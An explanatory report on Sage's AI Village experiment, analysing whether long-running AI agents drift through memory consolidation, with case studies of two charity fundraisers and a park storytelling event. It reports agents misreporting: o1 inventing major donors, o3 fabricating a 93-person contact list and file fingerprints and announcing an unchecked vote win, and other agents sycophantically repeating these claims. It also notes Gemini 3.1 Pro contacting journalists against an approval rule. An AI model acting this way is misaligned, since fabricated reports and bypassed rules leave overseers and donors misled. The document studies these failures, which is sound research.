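# The AI Village: what Sage's long-running experiment with frontier models shows about drift

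## How the AI Village works and what drift would mean

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents built on models from several companies work side by side on open-ended tasks, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Each agent is a running copy of a language model with its own computer and online accounts, and a memory that it writes itself. The agents talk in a shared group chat, and anyone can watch them live or replay earlier days on the project's website. The nonprofit Sage runs the experiment through AI Digest, its project for showing the public what current AI systems can do. Sage also publishes the newsletter AI Village (2026) under the name Sage Future Inc.

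Adam Binksmith founded AI Digest, but the idea for the Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Tekofsky, a member of Binksmith's team, writes in *Season 1 Recap* that Kokotajlo proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the whole process. Sage tried the format with four agents and a single shared goal. Binksmith gives the start date as 1 April 2025 in *How the AI Village works*, while AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* and website timeline both count from 2 April.

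In April 2025, the Village had four agents working about two hours each weekday. By June 2026 it had more than 15, working four hours a day. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, later counted 27 agents working eight hours a day in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The experiment was still running in late November 2026. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* reproduces one agent's memory, dated 20 November, which describes a joint effort to take a census of the world's AI agents.

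In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo (2025) announced a $100,000 donation to the project and called the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what autonomous agents can do and tend to do. He likened it to a row of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. That is a comparison between models, which Sage planned for from the beginning. A week after the start, Binksmith promised in *Introducing the AI Village* to add more capable models as companies released them. Studying drift instead means following one agent over time. Sage is interested in this too, and Binksmith writes that the team rarely removes agents because it wants to see what culture emerges and whether it shifts over months. The two aims conflict, because adding new models for comparison changes the surroundings that need to stay stable when following one agent.

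### One agent's loop

The model at the centre of an agent only takes in text and images and returns text. The rest of the agent is scaffolding, the software that builds the model's prompt, carries out its commands and stores its memory.

As Binksmith describes the cycle, the Village's server first assembles a prompt. The prompt opens with text by Sage's staff about the agent's situation and the available tools. Next come the agent's memory, recent messages in the group chat, and the agent's recent actions with the reasoning it produced while taking them. The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing a line or sending a chat message. The server executes that instruction on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The cycle repeats until the Village closes for the day.

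The computers are ordinary Linux machines with internet access, and the agents may install any software on them. Binksmith said in *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his team had adapted the software from a computer-use demonstration by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Agents can also run text commands directly, without needing screenshots. Each agent has a Google account for email and documents and a GitHub account for storing code.

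Nearly all the agents run on the same scaffolding. The Gemini models get two extra reminders, one of which tells them to look up a button's coordinates before clicking. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works through text commands alone. To check whether its general-purpose scaffolding was limiting the models' performance, Sage ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in scaffolding based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and noticed no major difference in competence.

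The model itself retains nothing between prompts. If an agent continues on Tuesday from where it stopped on Monday, that is because the server has included Monday's text in its prompt.

### Memory consolidation

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which a few hours of clicks, screenshots and chat would fill. The scaffolding therefore divides an agent's work into sessions, linked by a step called memory consolidation. After about 40 actions, it encourages the agent to use a "consolidate" tool, which prompts the model to write down everything it wants to keep from its current context. The server appends this entry to the existing memory, clears the context, and starts a new session in which the agent sees the updated memory.

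An agent cannot keep appending to its memory forever, because the memory would outgrow the context window. When the memory passes a set length, the agent must rewrite it in a shorter form. Sage encourages the agents to keep as much as they can and refuses rewrites that are too short, to prevent sudden large losses. A memory file from May 2026 that AI Digest published includes one agent's reasoning during such a rewrite. The agent restated its instructions: keep essentially all the information, cut the redundancy, produce at least 7,500 characters (about 1,200 words), and expect the result to replace the old memory exactly. In the same month, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut a memory of about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, and the software rejected the attempt. The software had already accepted an entry of about 6,500 characters from another agent, because that agent was appending and the minimum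 applies only to rewrites.

By late November 2026, Kimi K2.6, an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model, had taken 123,110 computer actions in 3,257 sessions since joining in April, or about 38 per session. If each session ended in a consolidation, the agent had edited or extended its account of its own past more than 3,000 times in seven months.

Agents keep their memory when the goal changes. An agent that finishes a fundraiser on Friday and starts on a chess tournament on Monday still has its notes from the fundraiser, which is why Binksmith counts the Village's agents among the longest-running continuous AI agents. But their memory is patchy. He reports that an agent will sometimes stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. Other agents may remind it, or it may come across its own old projects. It can also use a history-search tool, though this helps only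 if it suspects it has forgotten something. The tool takes a question about a range of dates and returns an answer from another AI that has read the full chat transcript for that period.

Kozobarich points out that repeated summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts that came with them. This is probably a bigger problem than forgetting. Within a session, an agent can check its action log when something looks wrong. After several consolidations, it may have only a sentence such as "that issue has been resolved", which it takes as settled. Claude Opus 4.5 described the result as "I inherit myself in summary form." An agent can therefore come to treat a guess as a fact without any new evidence, which makes consolidation the obvious place to look for drift.

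Still, agents don't always act on what is in their memory. On 25 May 2026 Sage made memory the agents' task for the day, and most of them moved their notes into files on GitHub and kept a short internal memory that pointed to them. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 examined one of its own failures from the week before. Its memory had contained a rule to check the chat for its earlier messages before sending feedback, but it had sent duplicates anyway. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves." An alarming line in a memory file therefore does not prove that the agent acts on it. Researchers studying drift also can't assume that nothing has changed because a memory looks harmless, since the agents keep notes in outside files too.

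### How the agents get their goals

Sage gives all the agents a shared task, called the village goal. In 2025 each goal lasted one to four weeks; by mid-2026 a new one usually started each Monday. A staff member announces the goal in the group chat, and the staff-written part of every agent's prompt includes a reminder, so agents don't have to rely on their own notes to remember it. Some goals involve working together and others competing, and occasionally the agents choose for themselves. An agent may also have an individual goal, which appears below the village goal in its prompt.

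In the kickoff message of 25 May 2026, for example, Tekofsky said the previous goal, running a YouTube channel, was finished and suggested that the agents note this in their memories. She assigned the four most capable agents to one chat room and everyone else to another. She then gave them the new goal, explained how the memory system worked, offered some advice on how to begin, and set a deadline for the end of the day. After a message like this, part of what is in an agent's memory comes from Sage, even though the agent wrote it down.

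After the kickoff, the staff mostly keep quiet. According to Binksmith, they usually sent one to four steering messages a week when the agents ran for 20 hours a week. Staff write when they have to pause the Village for repairs, or when an agent is confused for a good reason, such as an instruction that Sage forgot to give. They sometimes step in when agents have strayed far from the goal, but often they choose not to, to see how far the agents will go. How long an agent stays off its task therefore depends partly on how long Sage waits to step in, which makes the length of an episode an imperfect measure of its seriousness.

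The count of staff messages also understates how much the agents were steered. By 2026 the software automatically nudged idle agents, and AI Digest records that Gemini 3.5 Flash received four nudges in the single day devoted to memory. Agents must ask for approval before they contact real people, and a refusal comes with a prompt to drop the idea. In the first months, any visitor to the website could also write in the group chat, and many did, sometimes to help the agents and sometimes to have them run the visitors' own errands.

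### What drift would mean

Nothing that happens in the Village changes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. The server sends prompts and receives text, and no step in this loop trains the model on the day's events. After a year, an agent has the same weights as on its first day, unless the company has replaced the model it serves under that name. Any drift caused by an agent's experience in the Village must therefore come through the text and screenshots in the model's context, whether from its memory, its saved files, or the chat and web pages it reads.

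One village goal came close to breaking this rule. In late May 2026, Sage asked a group of agents to fine-tune a leader for themselves by training an existing model further on examples they chose. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the agents used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, to create a new agent based on Kimi K2.6. The weights of the agents that trained the leader did not change, and the leader's own weights stayed fixed once it started work.

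That leader also provides a small example of how experience can change an agent without changing its weights. On 29 May it opened the Village's public website, which was showing a live picture of its own screen. The leader thought the screen belonged to another agent that had got stuck, and tried to help by clicking on it. Each click changed its own screen, and so the picture, and it kept clicking and told the chat that the leader seemed to be in a loop. After the other agents worked out what was happening, it wrote an instruction into its memory never to open that website again. A permanent version of the leader, which according to AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* joined on 1 June, reviewed its predecessor's memory within minutes of receiving its accounts and could read the instruction there.

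Drift is a lasting change in what one agent pursues or how it behaves, arising from its own accumulated experience and not from a new model, task or rule. The change must last to count as drift because a model's output is partly random, so the same agent may act differently on the same prompt. Value drift, a narrower and more worrying case, is drift in what an agent treats as worth pursuing, as distinct from its skill or its beliefs about its surroundings. The leader's new caution about a website would count as drift if it lasted, but not as value drift, because the leader had only learned to avoid a trap and went on coordinating its team as before.

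Several other things can look like drift, most simply a change of model. Two weeks into the first fundraiser, Sage replaced OpenAI's o1 with its successor, o3, so anyone who compared "the OpenAI agent" at the beginning and end of that month would be comparing two different systems. Much of the improvement Sage reports also comes from new models. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky contrasts spring models that abandoned goals with winter models that stayed on task. These are different generations of models, so the difference could arise without any single agent changing.

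A new task can be harder to spot, particularly when it is odd. From July 2026 Kimi K2.6 spent months studying what it called psychoactive prompts for language models. It ran experiments on itself, with consent clauses and wellbeing checklists, and tried to recruit almost every other agent as a participant. Its individual goal for the period was to maximise its knowledge and experience of such prompts, so the topic is not evidence of drift, even if it looks like a private obsession without that context. However, the procedures around the experiments also grew. AI Digest, in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes a detector that grew from 4 layers to 18 and checkpoints that on some days blocked more experiments than the agent ran. The goal's wording did not require this. A change in how an agent works while its task stays the same is at least a candidate for drift, though other agents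 and Sage's software may have contributed.

A rule can quickly change what agents do without changing the underlying tendency. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the early agents constantly wrote Google Docs, probably, he thought, because their prompt mentioned Google's office software. He suggested that they use the chat instead, and they agreed to ban Google Docs. They then began writing documents in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, which was worse because they could not share the files. A weekly count of Google Docs would have shown a sharp drop after the ban but missed that the agents were still in the habit of writing documents.

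Changes of model, task and rule come from outside the agent, so they are not drift. A false belief can be drift in the broad sense if it grows out of the agent's own experience and lasts. Here, a belief means only a statement in the agent's memory or context on which its actions depend. For example, Tekofsky writes that during a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro logged repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that the next misclick would also be a system fault. But an agent that stops listing products because it believes the shop is broken may still treat selling them as worth doing. One can test this by correcting the belief and seeing whether the agent goes back to work, which would show that its values had not changed.

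Unlike all of these, lack of skill doesn't require anything to change. Binksmith said that the older models from companies other than Anthropic often missed the buttons they were trying to click until his team gave them a function that returns a button's coordinates. An agent with that weakness will do well at a debate and badly at running an online shop. If it then switches from the shop to writing reports, which it can do, an observer may conclude that it has lost interest in the goal, even though it has always been bad at clicking.

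To establish value drift, one would need an agent that understood its situation and could do the work, but started choosing to do something else and kept choosing it while its model, task and rules stayed the same. Even then, the agent might have been like that all along. For example, a model may come out of training with a tendency to make spreadsheets, and an agent that leaves its first goal to make a spreadsheet and does the same with its tenth has shown a steady disposition. One can check for this by giving a fresh copy of the same model, with an empty memory, the same task under the same conditions. If the fresh copy behaves like the original agent, accumulated experience isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

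The ordinary Village has no such control, which Tekofsky lists first among the project's limitations. She explains that each model has one persistent copy with one memory, so the setup cannot separate what is inherent in the model from what that copy's history has produced. She asks whether a fresh Gemini would also have come to expect system faults, but does not answer. The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 does not provide this control, because it ran on different software and built up its own memory, and Sage compared only the copies' competence.

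Sage came closest to the right comparison after the leader experiment. The agents had specified a leader that did little more than hand out tasks, and the one they built pushed them along with orders in capital letters. AI Village then asked separate copies of some of the same models what makes a good leader. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended empowerment over micromanagement, and GPT-5.5, whose counterpart in the Village had set the leader's personality, also argued against micromanagement. Sage wondered whether the agents' long history had predisposed them to simpler preferences, but concluded that a single run could not settle it. That caution is justified because the two groups had different tasks. The separate copies only had to describe a good leader, while the agents in the Village had to build one that worked, and people who do both also give different answers.

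## The charity fundraiser of 2025 and its repeat in 2026

For the village's first goal, Sage asked the agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. A year later, Sage gave the same task to a newer and more capable group of agents, which raised about a quarter as much. Almost everything except the task differed between the two runs, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how agents change over time.

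### The first run, April to May 2025

The first fundraiser lasted from 2 April to 9 May 2025. Tekofsky counts 30 days at about two hours a day, while AI Digest counts 38 days on its timeline, which includes days when the Village did not run. The four starting agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI.

The agents first had to choose a charity. GPT-4o favoured the World Wildlife Fund, while o1 looked up the top picks of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar, and made a comparison spreadsheet. The group settled on Helen Keller International, whose vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500 by o1's figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a donation page on JustGiving, and the agents had raised $300 by the time Binksmith wrote about the project a week after the start. They later added a page for the Malaria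 Consortium, which o1 described in its notes as the option for European donors, and aimed for $3,500 for each charity. In their last-day appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, they reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 for the Malaria Consortium. Sage gives the same amounts, which total $1,984, or 28% of the combined target.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that donors could see, and Tekofsky calls it unambiguously the top performer. Besides the donation page, it set up a Twitter account, hosted a question-and-answer session, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways to do good. It also decided to thank donors by email, because donors who are thanked tend to give again. It opened Gmail, wrote the whole message and then made up an address to send it to. A human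 had to point out that the address was not real and that debugging would not help. The plan was sensible, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet never checked whether it had an email address to use. This was a lapse in competence rather than a sign of drift, because it was still working on the goal.

The other three contributed much less. AI Digest publishes a profile of each agent, with activity counts, an extract from its memory and a story by a Claude model that may contain errors. According to AI Digest's *o1*, o1 spent six days trying to email a single press release. In one attempt, Gmail kept treating the subject line as part of the recipient's address. o1 also took charge of Reddit, where it wrote comments to earn the reputation points it needed to post its own appeals. Reddit suspended its account as a bot before it had earned enough. When Binksmith asked o1 about the campaign's "major donors", it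 made up three philanthropists and a family foundation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to do the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was worse at them. AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the model tried to open a JustGiving account and got stuck at the checkbox for confirming that it was not a robot. GPT-4o spent most of its time paused. Binksmith reported in the first week that it kept pausing itself, first for a few seconds, then for a minute, and then for 12 hours as soon as the Village opened. Sage never found out why. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* lists 18 active hours in 12 days, against o1's 30 hours in 13. When it was active, GPT-4o repeatedly opened a drawing program while trying to check its email.

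Sage replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 on day 12, o1 with o3 on day 13, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23. These day numbers are Tekofsky's; AI Digest dates the first two changes to 15 and 16 April, the 14th and 15th calendar days of the run. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout. GPT-4.1 stayed awake, but it misreported other agents' activity and wrote documents that nobody used, and Sage eventually asked it to go back to sleep. o3 made images for the campaign and, according to AI Digest's *o3*, set up the spreadsheet that tracked donations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which later expressed despair, uploaded a banner image to Limewire, getting around a file-sharing problem that had stopped every other agent.

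Two of the departing agents had started behaving differently while their model and task stayed the same. GPT-4o's pauses grew longer over its first week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked through a range of documents until about day 13, then announced for days, in identical words, that it had just finished drafting a press release. It noticed the repetition but continued. A plausible explanation for both is that an agent sees its own recent actions in its prompt, so one pause or announcement can make the next more likely.

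That would be drift in behaviour, though not in values, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept turning down games and steering conversations back to the fundraiser. But other explanations are just as plausible. On GPT-4o's first day, someone in the chat told it to stop using the computer and it obeyed, which may have set a precedent. An agent can also repeat itself without a long history. In AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*, the newcomer posts 10 to 20 nearly identical status updates in quick succession, and when people ask it to stop, it acknowledges the request several times.

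Visitors to the chat both helped and hindered the agents. One suggested the profile picture that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used on Twitter. Others got the agents to plan trips to Warsaw, watch cat videos, tutor maths in Spanish and attempt an OnlyFans page, and Sage had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned. Sage's staff also intervened when the agents spent too long on Google Docs and progress trackers. The $1,984 therefore reflects human help and interference as well as the agents' own work.

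Donations also came in unevenly. o1 recorded a total of $400 in its last memory, from 15 April, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported $1,678 on 23 April. If both figures are roughly right, nearly two thirds of the final sum came in over those eight days. The team had just become stronger with the arrival of GPT-4.1 and o3, which may explain the jump, but the agents had also held a Twitter question-and-answer session on 14 April, and a few generous viewers could account for the whole increase. The agents' bookkeeping was also unreliable, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's separate figures for the two charities add up to $1,704, not $1,678.

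### The anniversary run, April 2026

Sage repeated the fundraiser for the Village's first anniversary. According to Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, the aim was to run the best current models for a similar number of hours and see how they did with full autonomy. The main participants were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they raised money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days. Other agents spent the period in a second chat room, playing a role-playing game that the Village had built.

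None of these six had taken part in the first fundraiser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only agent present for all of that fundraiser, left in February 2026, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. The new agents found $232 listed on one agent's page, mistook it for the previous year's total and celebrated beating it. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* records that Binksmith corrected them on day 378 of the Village. Gemini 3.1 Pro then replaced its earlier announcement with a correction in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*

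The agents' own running totals therefore call for some caution. In comments that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum voted down, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) claimed $65 from two donors on day 367 and $115 from three on day 371. By the time of the correction, it was claiming $320 from 12. AI Digest's final figure is $510 from 17 donors. *AI Village Turns 1* shows the donation page that Claude Opus 4.6 set up, listed under claude.opus.46.model, with $505 raised of a $5,000 goal. The campaign also took gifts through the charity's platform, which may explain the $5 difference.

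To raise this money, the agents produced far more than their predecessors had. They built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia quiz and a game about supply logistics. They also made promotional videos and wrote a poem that would unlock at $500 and a guide to getting employers to match donations. Tekofsky considers this a more impressive performance than the previous year's, and judging by the products alone she is right, but very little of the work reached people who might donate.

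One reason was the approval rule for contacting people, which had not constrained the first group when it emailed news outlets and tried to build a presence on Reddit. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro explained that the 2026 agents had to submit each plan for outreach on Reddit, GitHub or the Effective Altruism Forum, and that several requests were waiting for review. A bug in the new approval tool lost all of one day's requests. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the agent still pitched the story to journalists until a staff member reminded it that it wasn't allowed to.

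In 2026 the agents could post on X, on the programmers' blogging site DEV.to, and on a growing number of platforms built for AI agents. They did most of their promotion on the agent platforms. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, and by Tekofsky's count wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. On X, GPT-5.4 barely reached 10 followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds in 2025. GPT-5.4 also developed a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's chat history to see what was going on.

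The 2026 run was more autonomous than the first, but the agents still had human help, even though Sage had closed the village chat to the public. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also suggested making a game, and pointed out that links in the video descriptions were cut off and that a thank-you letter generator misled donors about who was thanking them. AI Digest reports that the agents fixed such problems each time.

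### Why the total fell

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow along. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, and in 2026 they could no longer talk to the agents in the chat. Agents had also become common at work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less novel. She also notes that the agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs, which generally have no money to give.

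The donors' messages suggest that many who wrote them were rewarding the agents at least as much as supporting the charity. In 2025 one donor to the Malaria Consortium wrote "Good work, agents!" and another "Good job Claude!" In 2026 people congratulated the agents on their anniversary and called them trailblazers. If so, the total reflects how much people enjoyed the Village more than how good the agents were at fundraising, and it isn't surprising that more capable models raised less.

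The point about promotion to other AIs is less clear. Some agents have people behind them, and at least two of the 17 donors had come across the Village this way. One left a message on the 2026 page with his own copy of Claude Opus 4.6, after both got to know the Village through its outreach to outside agents. Another had helped Gemini 3.1 Pro verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Posting to human audiences might have raised more, but Sage has not tested this with the same agents.

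| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 near the end |
| Memory at the start | No earlier village goals | Notes from earlier goals, including a week of contact with outside agents; none from the first fundraiser |
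| Human access | Visitors wrote in the group chat | Agent-only chat; some feedback through other channels |
| Outreach rules | Agents emailed news outlets and used Reddit | Prior approval for unsolicited contact with people |
| Main audience | People on Twitter and viewers of the Village | Other AI agents |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Supporters | 26, if nobody gave to both charities | 17 |
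| Total | $1,984 | $510 |

The two runs differ in every row of the table, and several of the differences would be expected to lower the total. Two runs with so few donors are not enough to estimate the effect of each difference. The average gift fell from about $76 to $30. At the 2025 average, the 17 donors of 2026 would have given about $1,300, so smaller gifts account for at least as much of the fall in the total as the loss of donors. Waning interest could explain both, but so could the absence of two or three generous people.

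The same problem affects any claim about the agents' conduct. The most striking change is that the 2025 group appealed to people, while the 2026 group spent most of its effort on other AIs. Tekofsky suggests that the 2026 agents were carrying on in the spirit of the previous week, when their goal was to interact with agents outside the Village. If notes from that week were still influencing them after the task changed, this would be a case of drift. But the approval rule also pushed them toward other AIs by making human audiences slow to reach. The platforms for agents were new as well, and the 2025 group might have behaved the same way if they had existed then.

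Two details count against a deeper change in the agents' goals. First, according to AI Digest, they shifted from flooding agent platforms to engaging with people after receiving criticism. Agents that had stopped pursuing donations would have had less reason to respond. Second, Kimi K2.6, which joined in the last days with no memory of the week of outside contact, soon began spamming the same kind of message boards. It may have copied the others or brought the tendency from its training, but either way it didn't need a long history of its own to behave this way.

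Tekofsky does not claim to have isolated a cause. She compares the Village to anthropological fieldwork and points out that the first fundraiser run by AI agents can only happen once. Sage could give the 2026 models the 2025 rules and an open chat, but the idea was no longer new to the audience.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro's list of threads

Following one agent through the 2026 run avoids most of these problems. During the fundraiser, Sage's team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was using part of its memory for a long list of discussion threads it must not open. Its stated reason was to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Read on its own, this looks like an agent that is confused about where it is and is trying to stay sane.

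Tekofsky traced the list back through earlier versions of the memory to a practical reminder. Gemini 3.1 Pro had noticed that the Village's agents were mostly replying to one another in circles on social media for AI agents, so it wrote down the identifiers of those threads to avoid wasting time posting in them. When it then consolidated its memory, it turned the reminder into a warning about its sanity, although nothing had happened in between to justify the alarm.

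The consolidation kept the thread identifiers but lost the original reason for avoiding them, so later sessions would inherit a different explanation. The agent's behaviour did not have to change, since both versions listed the same threads to avoid, and avoiding them made sense for the fundraiser. An agent that believes certain pages threaten its sanity might start avoiding other pages too, but Tekofsky does not report that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so.

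It is also unclear how much the agent's history contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes like this about many things. In November 2026, it described a following of 63 accounts on a small social network in its memory as "secured, and held against structural decay", and AI Digest notes that it tends to develop a metaphysical vocabulary around whatever it is doing. The warning may therefore reflect the model's usual style more than anything built up over its first weeks in the Village. Sage could check by giving the original note to several fresh copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and asking each to compress it. If most of them also turned a list of dull threads into a threat, the cause would be the model and the act of summarising, and the same distortion could occur at any consolidation, including an agent's first.

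## The park event and the contact list that did not exist

When Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a list of dull threads into a warning about its sanity, the distortion stayed in that agent's memory. False statements can also spread between agents. During the Village's second goal, in the spring of 2025, four agents spent about a sixth of their running time looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

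### Who did what for the event

After the first fundraiser, Sage let the agents choose their next goal. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they wanted to write an interactive story together. Staff hinted that this was a modest project for a team of leading models, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to organise an event for 100 people. Starting in mid-May, they worked on it for 48 hours spread over 33 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part throughout. The fourth agent was GPT-4.1 at first, then o4-mini for a day, and Claude Opus 4 from 23 May.

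GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, "Resonance", in the chat, with several points where the audience would vote on what happened next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, made a sign-up form and promoted the event on Twitter. o3 took charge of finding a venue, with a budget it had invented. Over 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four. One venue cost $7,500. Staff eventually told the agents to stop searching and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

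People helped at almost every stage. A viewer offered to phone a library for the agents, then pointed out that they could book a room online. Others taught them to paste links into the chat, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had been typing the links from memory and getting them wrong. Sage found someone to stream the event but left the agents to find someone to run it on site. Larissa Schiavo, who worked with the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI Research, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet's appeal on Twitter the day before and volunteered.

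Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the votes. After the first vote, the slides led to a scene that made no sense. She told the agents in the chat, and they edited the slides so she could continue. The agents also tried to order her a cheese pizza but had no credit card. By coincidence, some cheese pizzas arrived from a nearby running group that had bought too many.

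Sage counted 23 people at the event on 18 June, while Schiavo recalls about 25. She knew most of them, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, though one person said they had flown in from Texas. Two days earlier, the sign-up form had eight responses. The agents had clearly reached some people on their own, but much of the turnout probably came through Schiavo, so attendance is a poor measure of how well the agents could promote an event.

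### How the list spread

The agents also needed people to invite. In June, o3 said it had a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought it was being told to create the file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The agents would have seen the same thing if a real list had been lost.

All four then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. o3 reported digital fingerprints (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that did not exist. Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and Sage's helpdesk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added three venues, and o3 added some media outlets. Finally the agents accepted that there was no list. On 13 June, Binksmith corrected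 a similar belief, that the sign-up form had received responses and lost them. He told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated this and "then you all recorded it to your memory."

Tekofsky estimates that each of the four agents spent more than eight hours on the list, or over 32 hours in total.

AI Digest's recap gives no reason for o3's original claim. The most likely explanation is a habit that AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* calls placeholder expansion. When Sage gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed a made-up username and password. When asked to build a personal website, again with an empty memory, it invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it. A placeholder does no harm while the agent knows it is one, but the agent can lose that detail when it consolidates its memory. Sage found that none of the other models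 in the Village had this habit.

These tests come close to the control that the ordinary Village lacks. o3 invents data even with an empty memory, so the inventing is not drift. Only the later step, when o3 loses track of what it invented, depends on its history. o4-mini also made things up on its first day in the Village, when it announced the length of a story draft it had never opened. However, AI Village does not trace the 93 contacts back to a placeholder, so in that case the explanation remains a guess.

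### Why the other agents agreed

Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents endorsed what o3 said because o3 had said it. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky adds that the agents mostly prompt each other and tend to encourage each other's mistakes. By AI Digest's count, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests o3 made over its whole stay and followed through on 71%. o3 agreed to all 51 requests it received, so it shared the other agents' readiness to agree.

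The other agents could contradict o3 when its claims were checkable. During the same goal, o3 had made itself the leader, and viewers asked for a public vote on whether it should stay. Without checking the result, o3 announced that it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, and o3 stepped down. The claim that the contact list existed was harder to disprove, because each failed search could equally mean that the file was lost.

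Experiments on groups of language models have found the same weakness. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), peers' wrong answers were more likely to mislead a model that was right than their correct answers were to help one that was wrong. The paper recommends treating other agents' answers as claims to check, not as votes. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested whether such an error lasts by exposing an agent to a group that agreed on something false, letting the agent store the discussion in memory, and later asking it the same question alone. Kozobarich reports that the agents adopted the false claims. In the Village, an agent's notes about the list could likewise omit that the claim came from o3.

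*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two causes of false agreement. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake independently, or agents may defer to what the others seem to think. The second cause fits better here, because the four agents came from three companies and took the claim from o3.

But the agents did not take up everything they shared with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro made illustrations for the story and emailed one to all the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini then seems to have forgotten about the pictures, and Sage recovered them from Gemini's computer after the event. Sage doesn't know why the fictional list entered every agent's memory when the real pictures did not. The list may have spread because o3's claim came with a job for the others to do.

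### The spreadsheet that did exist

Two months later, the agents reported another missing file, and this time the staff were wrong. The agents were planning a project called the Global Data Mosaic, in which people around the world would send in photos and environmental readings. Most of the agents could not type in its online form. On 15 August, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 made what it called an environment matrix, a table of the agents' browser settings, to diagnose the problem.

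o3 then lost the table. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes how it spent almost all of the next goal, a contest to complete games, looking for the spreadsheet in its Google Drive and browser history. When the agents asked Sage for help, the staff couldn't find the file either. As Tekofsky tells it, the staff thought the agents were hallucinating, and the agents thought the staff were gaslighting them. In fact the spreadsheet existed, and o3 had simply forgotten to name it.

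The staff's guess was reasonable, because o3 had made the same kind of claim in June and they had looked for the file. But searching by name can't distinguish a file that doesn't exist from one that has no name. o3's action log would have been better evidence, because creating a spreadsheet takes a series of clicks and keystrokes. Researchers can check such claims against the AI Village dataset, which contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use. Someone who relied on the staff's judgement at the time would have counted the spreadsheet as another of o3's inventions. Later accounts differ on what was in it. Tekofsky says it held the project's data, not browser settings.

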